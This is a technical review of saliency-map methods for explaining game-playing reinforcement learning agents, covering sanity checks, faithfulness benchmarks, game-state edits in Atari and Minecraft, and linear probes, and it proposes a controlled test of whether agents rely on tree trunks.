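The tests have also drawn criticism. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) point out that many test images contain a single object, which a trained and an untrained network may both highlight for good reason. They built images from pairs of photographs, such as an espresso next to a baboon, in which only one photograph determined the label. Guided backpropagation also passed on these images, because its maps for the trained network marked only the relevant photograph, while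 those for an untrained network marked both. Yona and Greenfeld didn't test Grad-CAM, but they conclude that passing may not be enough to separate good methods from bad ones.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that the tests can even favour worse maps. Random noise gets an excellent score because two noise maps have nothing in common. The researchers explain why a good map should change only partly. If the early layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no later layer can use it, whether its weights are trained or random, so the grass should stay dark in both maps. In their experiments, guided backpropagation did poorly when they randomised weights but beat several gradient methods when they covered parts of the image.

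Multiplying by the input also makes maps from trained and randomised networks more similar. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, studied integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one and then multiplies the result by the difference between the two images. Leaving out the multiplication roughly halved the similarity. Grad-CAM multiplies its weights by feature maps instead of the image, so its maps could similarly keep the structure of those feature maps.

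Two policies on the same frozen encoder have identical feature maps for a given frame and differ only in their channel weights, so their Grad-CAM maps will inevitably look somewhat alike. A useful control would be to train a second policy on the same encoder with the recorded actions shuffled among the frames. If its maps marked the enemies as clearly as the real policy's maps do, the heat would mostly reflect what the encoder detects, not how the agent chooses its actions. The game study has no such control. Following Yona and Greenfeld, the best frames for this control would contain several objects, only some of which matter to the action.

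### Faithfulness benchmarks for transformers

Benchmarks usually measure faithfulness by removing parts of the image and watching the output. *What Helps—and What Hurts* does this for vision transformers by blacking out 196 patches one at a time. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) defines the score as

$$\text{Faithfulness} = \text{AUC}_{\text{least important first}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{most important first}}$$

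where AUC is the area under the curve of the network's output as patches disappear. A good map should keep the output high for a long time in the first order and make it drop quickly in the second.

On ImageNet photographs, attention rollout scored 0.27, relevance propagation 0.34, AGCAM (which combines attention weights with gradients) 0.37, and the paper's own method, BiCAM, 0.38. On a two-class test using another set of photographs, rollout fell to 0.15 while BiCAM rose to 0.46. Rollout's drop is expected because it produces the same map for every output. The second result is probably more relevant to game agents, since game frames usually contain several things that matter to different actions. The comparison doesn't include plain Grad-CAM.

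*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 methods, including Grad-CAM, on one convolutional network and seven networks with some form of transformer. The ranking of the methods on the convolutional network didn't reliably carry over to the transformers. Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ scored highest at placing their hottest point inside a box around the object on the convolutional network and most transformers. They did poorly on networks with linear attention, which needs less computation than standard attention.

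Much of that lead disappeared when the researchers used exact object outlines instead of boxes. A box around the main object often covers a large part of the picture, so a rough blob near the middle can get a perfect score. In transformers whose patches can all exchange information, maps from the Grad-CAM family were also sensitive to slight changes in the image, while rollout maps were stable but poorly placed. Successive game frames differ slightly, so this sensitivity could make the highlighted regions move around even when the agent's behaviour hardly changes.

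Faithfulness correlation, one of the benchmark's faithfulness measures, barely separated the methods. It tests whether hiding random sets of pixels changes the output most when those pixels had the most heat. A single faithfulness score is therefore weak grounds for choosing a method, and a method that does well on one encoder may do badly on another.

Jeanneret and colleagues point out that removal curves from different networks aren't directly comparable if the networks differ in how confident their outputs are. Suppose blacking out a Minecraft frame lowers one agent's probability of attacking from 0.9 to 0.1 and another's from 0.6 to 0.5. The first agent can get a much larger difference between the two areas even if both maps rank the patches equally well. Jeanneret and colleagues remove this advantage by rescaling each network's average curve by its own highest and lowest values. But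 rescaling magnifies fluctuations in the second agent's curve eight times as much as in the first's, so the second agent's score would need many more frames to be equally reliable.

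## Testing what a map suggests by changing the game

Even a map that marks exactly the cells an action depends on shows only their location. If a Minecraft agent's map highlights a tree trunk, the policy may be responding to wood, anything brown, a vertical edge or any solid block within reach. A researcher can tell these apart by changing the game, for example by replacing the trunk with a stone pillar and seeing whether the agent still attacks.

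Researchers seldom run experiments to test what a saliency map suggests. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims about game agents, in 11 of the papers, that used saliency maps as evidence. In all 46, researchers treated the hot areas as what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they went on to explain its behaviour. Only three claims had further experimental support. In one case, researchers suspected that a Seaquest agent ignored its oxygen supply, so they ran it several more times and found that it mostly died of suffocation. In another, they added a pellet beside a path that a Ms. Pac-Man agent seemed to have memorised, and the agent went past without eating it. Most later work has also relied on inspecting maps by eye. In 2025 Beylier and colleagues knew of only two studies that had analysed agents' saliency maps systematically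 and quantitatively.

Some of the 46 claims would be hard to test at all. One was that a Seaquest agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and it is unclear what observation could prove that wrong. Atrey and colleagues therefore recommend a fixed form for such claims:

$$\{X\}\ \text{is salient} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the agent has learned}\ \{R\}\ \text{resulting in}\ \{B\}$$

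$X$ is a set of things on the screen, $R$ is what the agent has learned to represent, and $B$ is its behaviour over many frames. In the Minecraft example, the claim is that the trunk is hot on the heatmap, so the agent has learned to recognise wood within reach and therefore holds down the attack button until the log breaks. If this is right, the agent should stop attacking when the wood is changed to stone.

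### Editing pixels and editing the game

A researcher can edit a frame after the game has drawn it, or change the game's internal state and let the game draw a new frame. Pasting a grey square over a tree trunk creates a frame that Minecraft could never show, and the agent may react to the square rather than to the missing trunk. If the researcher deletes the trunk from the game world instead, Minecraft draws the new frame with the right background and lighting.

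Atrey and colleagues call a change made only to the pixels a distortion. They prefer edits to the game state that leave the concept in question intact, such as mirroring a Breakout wall, which keeps the tunnel through it. They also warn of "fat-hand" edits, which change more than the researcher intended. For example, moving the player's character across the map also changes its distance from every enemy.

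State edits require access to the game's internals. Atrey and colleagues used Toybox, a set of rewritten Atari games in which a researcher can set every object's position. Original games are harder to edit because their source code is usually secret. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), Blüml, Tatai and colleagues edited games without the source code by overwriting values in the Atari console's memory while the game ran. This gave them more than 200 variations of 33 games.

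### Three claims about Atari agents

Atrey and colleagues tested three claims with three kinds of saliency map: pixel gradients (Jacobian saliency), blurring (perturbation saliency), and masking one object at a time (object saliency).

In Breakout, a bat bounces a ball at a wall of bricks, and strong agents often dig a tunnel so that the ball bounces behind the wall. The maps highlighted the tunnel, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the heat should follow the tunnel when the whole wall shifts sideways. Instead, the heat weakened when the bricks moved left and strengthened when they moved right. Moving the ball and the bat left as well didn't restore the pattern. The heat therefore depended partly on the tunnel's position.

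In Amidar, a maze game, saliency was often as high on the displayed score as on the player's character. The agent may have used the score to track its place in a memorised route. The researchers changed the displayed score in four ways: resetting it to zero every few steps, replacing it with random numbers, holding it constant, or starting it at 3,000 and counting down. All four changed how much reward the agent collected, typically because it died early, but object saliency on the score stayed close to its pattern in the unmodified game. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.041 to 0.274.

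The paper describes all but one of these correlations as insignificant, although its table gives p-values below 0.001 for three of the four. The conclusion still holds, because even a correlation of 0.274 accounts for less than 8 percent of the variation. Some of the correlation may also be an artefact, because the researchers set the saliency to zero and carried the last reward forward after a death.

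The score maps weren't wrong, however, since tampering with the score harmed the agent's play, which means the agent did depend on it. But the amount of heat didn't show which changes would do harm, or why. Part of the harm may also come from unfamiliarity, because editing the game state can produce frames that never occur in normal play, such as those with a score counting down from 3,000.

The last claim was that enemies in Amidar become more salient as they approach the player, because the agent has learned to avoid them. Over 1,000 frames, the correlation between an enemy's distance and its object saliency ranged from −0.298 to 0.119 across the five enemies. When the researchers moved enemies closer or further away, the correlations ranged from −0.063 to 0.039, and none was distinguishable from zero.

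In the blurring maps for the same test, all five enemies were somewhat hotter when they were near during ordinary play, with correlations between distance and heat from −0.19 to −0.32. When the researchers changed the distance themselves, the pattern clearly reappeared for only one enemy, and it was weak there (−0.126). Something that usually accompanies a nearby enemy, such as a particular part of the maze, may have produced most of the original pattern.

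In the tunnel and enemy tests, the researchers measured how the heatmaps changed but not what the agent did. The results are evidence against treating those heatmaps as signs of aiming and avoidance, but the agent may still have aimed at the shifted tunnel or dodged the relocated enemies.

### Whether this applies to Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM was not among the methods tested, so the correlations are not direct evidence about it. Whichever method produces the map, though, a hot region is not necessarily the reason for the agent's action. Grad-CAM is also closely related to pixel gradients, since both describe the effect of small changes.

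Grad-CAM might pass the Breakout test even if the policy ignores tunnels on one side of the screen. It gives each channel a single weight, so the heat could follow the tunnel to that side anyway. This may not happen, because the software recalculates the weights for each frame. Still, heat that follows an object is weaker evidence for Grad-CAM than for pixel gradients, so a test should also measure the agent's actions.

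### Blurring one spot at a time

Perturbation saliency measures the effect of a pixel edit directly instead of estimating it from a gradient. To test the spot at $(i,j)$, Greydanus and colleagues blend the current frame $I_t$ with a blurred copy $A(I_t)$:

$$\Phi(I_t,i,j) = I_t\odot(1-M_{ij}) + A(I_t)\odot M_{ij}$$

The mask $M_{ij}$ is strongest at the spot and fades over a few pixels. If $\pi_u$ is the list of action logits, the spot's score is

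$$S(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi_u(I_{1:t}) - \pi_u(I'_{1:t})\rVert^2$$

where $I'_{1:t}$ is the same sequence of frames with only the latest one blurred. Suppose blurring an enemy changes two logits from 2 and 1 to 1 and 1.5. The score is then $\frac{1}{2}(1^2 + 0.5^2) = 0.625$. Squaring removes the direction of the change, so the map doesn't show whether the enemy encouraged firing or discouraged it.

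The method is much slower than Grad-CAM. Greydanus and colleagues used 80 × 80 frames and tested a spot every five pixels, so each map required 256 extra runs of the network. With the same spacing, a 224 × 224 frame would require about 2,000 runs.

They also tested the method on agents trained to copy an expert player. A row of extra pixels at the top of the screen gave these agents an obvious shortcut by showing the expert's most likely action. For a control group, those pixels were random. The researchers couldn't tell the two groups apart by how they played, but the saliency maps clearly differed in all three games. After seeing the maps, 58.1 percent of 31 students correctly picked the control agent as the more robust one, up from 35.5 percent before. This is good evidence that blurring can expose a blatant shortcut in an agent trained by copying, as the agents in the 22-encoder study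 were.

The main objection to blurring is that blurred frames never occur in play. Atrey and colleagues point out that a network's output may not be meaningful on pictures that the game can't produce, so a large change in the logits might only show that the blurred frame was unusual. Blurring can also miss objects that matter. A nearby tree trunk in Minecraft is a wide area of brown that looks much the same after a slight blur, so a blurring map could mark the trunk as unimportant even if the agent would stop attacking without it.

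### How perturbation maps did in a benchmark

Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, compared five perturbation methods on agents for four games, using 1,000 frames from each. They first randomised the agents' weights layer by layer, as in the randomisation tests for Grad-CAM. Randomising the output layer, which most directly influences the choice of action, had little effect on the Greydanus method's maps. The researchers attributed this to the method adding up the changes in every action's output. When they counted only the change in the chosen action's output, the maps became much more sensitive to that layer.

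For their main test, they hid the whole frame and then uncovered it 84 pixels at a time, starting with the pixels the map ranked highest. With a good map, the agent's output should recover quickly. The table gives the average area under the resulting curve for the Ms. Pac-Man agent's Q-value, where higher is better.

| Map | Hidden pixels are black | Hidden pixels are random noise |
|---|---|---|
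| Masking with black squares | 3.08 | 0.54 |
| Masking with grey squares | 0.32 | 2.98 |
| Blurring (Greydanus) | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| RISE, which hides many random regions at once | 1.01 | 1.10 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.85 |

Masking with black squares did best when the test also used black, but worse than a random map when the test used noise. Grey squares showed the reverse. The scores varied a lot between frames, but Huber and colleagues also found that scores depended on the filling in other games. No method did well throughout. In Frostbite and Space Invaders, random maps had higher averages than all the methods in the main comparison on the measure that isolates the choice of action, when the test used noise.

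A perturbation map therefore shows how the agent reacts to one kind of alteration to the frame. Running the network on an altered frame avoids Grad-CAM's linear approximation, but it doesn't show what information the agent uses unless the alteration corresponds to a specific claim about the game.

### Changing what happens in the game

In Pong, the built-in opponent moves up when the ball is above its bat and down when the ball is below, so the opponent's position indicates the ball's height. Blüml and colleagues describe earlier work by Delfosse and colleagues in which the maps marked the ball and both bats, as a person would hope. But the agents played worse when the researchers hid the opponent or changed its behaviour. The agents had been using the opponent's bat to estimate where the ball was, which the maps did not show.

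In one of the edited versions, the opponent stands still whenever the ball is moving towards the agent. This edit is well aimed because it disables only the suspected cue. The ball behaves as before, and each frame still looks like ordinary Pong.

Blüml and colleagues then made similar changes to many games. Most of the changes should make the games easier, such as stopping the traffic in a game about crossing a road. About 130 people tried 15 of the changed games, and their performance improved on 13. The most robust of the standard agents lost more than half its performance on 10. The researchers conclude that the agents had learned shortcuts. Their design rules out greater difficulty as an explanation, but not unfamiliarity. An agent that has only seen moving cars might fail among stationary ones without having used any particular shortcut. An edit therefore needs a control, a change that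 looks about as unusual but leaves the suspected cue alone.

Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability in Action*, came close to testing the tree-trunk claim with one of OpenAI's VPT agents for Minecraft. The agent's pixel-gradient maps centred on the tree while it chopped, though from a distance they marked the foliage more than the trunk. The researchers placed a villager in brown clothes under some leaves and fenced it in with invisible blocks. In about 30 percent of episodes, the agent punched the villager to death, which takes around 20 punches. The agent evidently did not need real wood to keep attacking. Repeating the test without the leaves, or with a villager in blue, would show which cue mattered.

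### A test for the tree trunk

Suppose the Grad-CAM maps of two encoders from Schäfer and colleagues, the frozen DINOv2 ViT-L/14 and the end-to-end ViT 256, both highlight the trunk in front of the agent. The following test would check whether the two agents rely on the trunk.

1. Write down the claim and the results that would count against it before running anything. Here the claim is that each agent recognises wood within reach and therefore attacks.
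2. Collect about 200 moments, each from a different world, when a trunk is at the crosshair and both maps are hot on it. Take half from each agent's own play. Save the state of the world and the 100 frames that led up to the moment.
3. Edit the world and let Minecraft redraw the frame. Make one version without the trunk, one with the tree two blocks to the left, one with white birch logs in place of brown oak, and one with a stone pillar in place of the trunk. As a control, replace a patch of ground that covers about as much of the screen.
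4. Run each agent through the 100 original frames and store its memory. From that same memory, show it the original frame and then each edited one, and record the attack logit every time.
5. Let the agents play whole episodes in worlds where every trunk has a new colour, in worlds where the ground has a new colour, and in unedited worlds, using the same world seeds for all three.

For an edit $e$, the effect measured in step 4 is

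$$\Delta_e = y(o_t, m_{t-1}) - y(o_t^{\,e}, m_{t-1})$$

where $y$ is the attack logit, $o_t$ and $o_t^{\,e}$ are the original and edited frames, and $m_{t-1}$ is the stored memory. Unlike the brightness of two heatmaps, this number means the same thing for both agents. A drop of 2 in the logit divides the odds of attacking by about seven.

A large drop in an action's logit can barely change what the agent does if the agent was nearly certain to begin with. Jucys and colleagues often saw attack probabilities above 99.99 percent when a tree was directly in front of the agent, which corresponds to a logit above 9. If an edit lowers the logit from 9 to 5, the agent still attacks more than 99 percent of the time. The probability is therefore worth reporting along with the drop in the logit.

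Removing the trunk works as a test on single frames but not over whole episodes. No agent can collect a log from a tree without a trunk, so success would fall to zero whatever the agent relied on, whereas changing the trunk's colour leaves the task possible.

| Result | What follows |
|---|---|
| The attack logit falls for stone but not for birch or the control, and success falls little with new trunk colours | Supports the claim that the agent recognises wood |
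| It falls for stone and for birch | The agent relies on the colour or pattern of oak bark |
| It falls when the trunk is gone but not for stone | The agent attacks any solid block within reach |
| It falls as much for the control as for the trunk | The agent reacts to unusual frames in general |
| It hardly changes for any edit | Counts against the claim, unless the agent is relying on its memory |
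| The logit holds up with new colours, but success over whole episodes falls | The colour matters at another stage, such as finding a tree from a distance |

The version with the tree moved to the left also tests whether the agent uses the tree's location. If it does, the attack logit should fall and the horizontal mouse output should shift left. If the agent keeps attacking the empty space, it may detect that there is a tree without registering where it is.

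Suppose the stone pillar lowers the attack logit by 4.0 for the DINOv2 agent and by 0.6 for the other, while the control edit lowers it by 0.3 and 0.5 respectively. The DINOv2 agent depends on the trunk being wood, and the other hardly does. Comparing the heatmaps would not have shown this difference, because both marked the same place.

Testing a change over whole episodes takes many repetitions. The DINOv2 agents chopped a tree in 32 percent of runs. If new trunk colours reduced this to 22 percent, the standard error of the difference would be about 6 percentage points with 100 episodes per condition, so the drop could be due to chance. With 300 episodes per condition, the standard error would be 3.6 points, and the drop would be fairly convincing. Comparing the drops of two encoders takes even more episodes, because both drops are uncertain.

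A single episode can be very misleading. Jucys and colleagues gave their agent enough logs to make a crafting table, and on the first try the agent threw them away and went to look for trees. They had to run more than 500 further episodes before it happened again.

### Edits to an agent with memory

Storing the agent's memory matters because an edit also affects later frames. Suppose the researcher removes the trunk and lets the game continue. After one frame, the agent's memory contains the edited picture. After a few more, the agent may have turned toward different scenery. After 20 frames, or one second, any change in the attack logit combines the effects of the current picture, the altered memory and the new surroundings. Atrey and colleagues, whose agents had no such memory, warn that repeated edits would work poorly on agents that have it.

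Editing frames can affect the VPT agent's outputs after those frames have passed. Jucys and colleagues filled the agent's 128-frame memory with pure red frames. Afterwards, the attack probability recovered within a few frames, but the probabilities for moving the camera took much longer. Inserting a single picture of the inventory screen still changed the agent's outputs by around 0.1 percent after the picture had left the 128-frame window.

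Returning to the saved moment after every edit prevents one edit from affecting the next. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) describes a tool that does this with physics puzzles, saving a puzzle halfway through and continuing it both with and without a change. In one run of a catapult puzzle, removing a deflector caused failure and shrinking the red ball didn't. In another run, which used a different strategy, the results were reversed. Averages can therefore hide large differences between moments. If the stone pillar lowers the attack logit by 2 on average, it may lower it by 4 in half the moments and not at all in the rest.

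With its memory kept fixed, the agent may go on attacking after the trunk is removed because it remembers seeing the trunk for the previous several seconds. To check this, one can redraw all 100 earlier frames without the trunk, following the same camera path, and run the agent through them. If removing the trunk from the last frame alone lowers the logit by 0.5 and removing it from every frame lowers it by 4, the agent relies mostly on its memory of the trunk.

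### What a probe adds

If turning the trunk to stone has no effect, the encoder may have failed to register the difference, or it may have registered it and the policy ignored it. A linear probe helps separate these cases. It predicts a property $p$ of the scene, such as the trunk's horizontal position, from the embedding $z$:

$$\hat{p} = w^{T}z + b$$

The usual measure of success on frames held back from fitting is

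$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (p-\hat{p})^2}{\sum (p-\bar{p})^2}$$

where $\bar{p}$ is the average of $p$. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that does no better than always guessing the average scores 0. For a yes-or-no property, such as whether the block at the crosshair is wood or stone, one would use a linear classifier and report its accuracy.

| | Editing the trunk changes the action | Editing the trunk doesn't change the action |
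|---|---|---|
| The probe succeeds | The information is there, and the policy probably uses it | The information is there, but the policy doesn't use it at this moment |
| The probe fails | The information may be there in a form that a linear probe can't read | The encoder may have lost the information |

The right-hand column matters most for someone choosing a frozen encoder. If the probe succeeds, training the policy on more or better data might be enough, but if it fails, a different encoder is probably better.

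Probing for the action as well as the scene can further narrow the possible explanations. *Reconstruction vs. Prediction Pre-Training of Discrete Video Representations for Continuous Control* (2026) fits two linear probes to the same frozen features, one for the physical state of a simulated body, such as its height and velocities, and another for the action taken. In Minecraft, an embedding might encode the trunk's position accurately but be of little use for predicting when a person attacks.

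A network can contain information that it doesn't use, so recent studies of game-playing networks also edit the information that a probe finds. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (2026) examines networks that learn to simulate Atari games. Linear probes recovered the ball's position in Pong with an $R^2$ of 0.97 in one network and 0.98 in another. The study then shifts the internal features along the direction the probe found and checks whether larger shifts change the network's predictions more. Large shifts in almost any direction will change the output somewhat, so this test is most convincing when compared with shifts of the same size in random directions.

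*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) provides stronger evidence, because the edit had a specific expected result. The researchers used probes to find where an agent in a box-pushing game represented its planned moves. They then wrote a worse plan into its memory to see whether the agent would follow it on levels with a shorter route. If the agent takes the longer route after this edit, its choice is hard to explain unless it uses the representation. The equivalent in Minecraft would be to alter the embedding so that it represents the trunk as further left, and see whether the agent turns left.

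In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a transformer to play a strategy game in which each player must find the opponent's hidden base. One of its 56 attention heads seemed to track where the base was. After the two sides had met but before the base was visible, the head's strongest attention fell on the correct patch of the map in 32 percent of turns, against 1.6 percent for a random guess. They measured this over 2,048 games, far more than the handful of frames behind most claims about heatmaps. Even so, they write that the results "do not establish its causal role in the policy", which is appropriate caution without an edit to the game. Switching the head off, or redirecting its attention to the wrong patch, would show whether the agent's army still goes to the right place.
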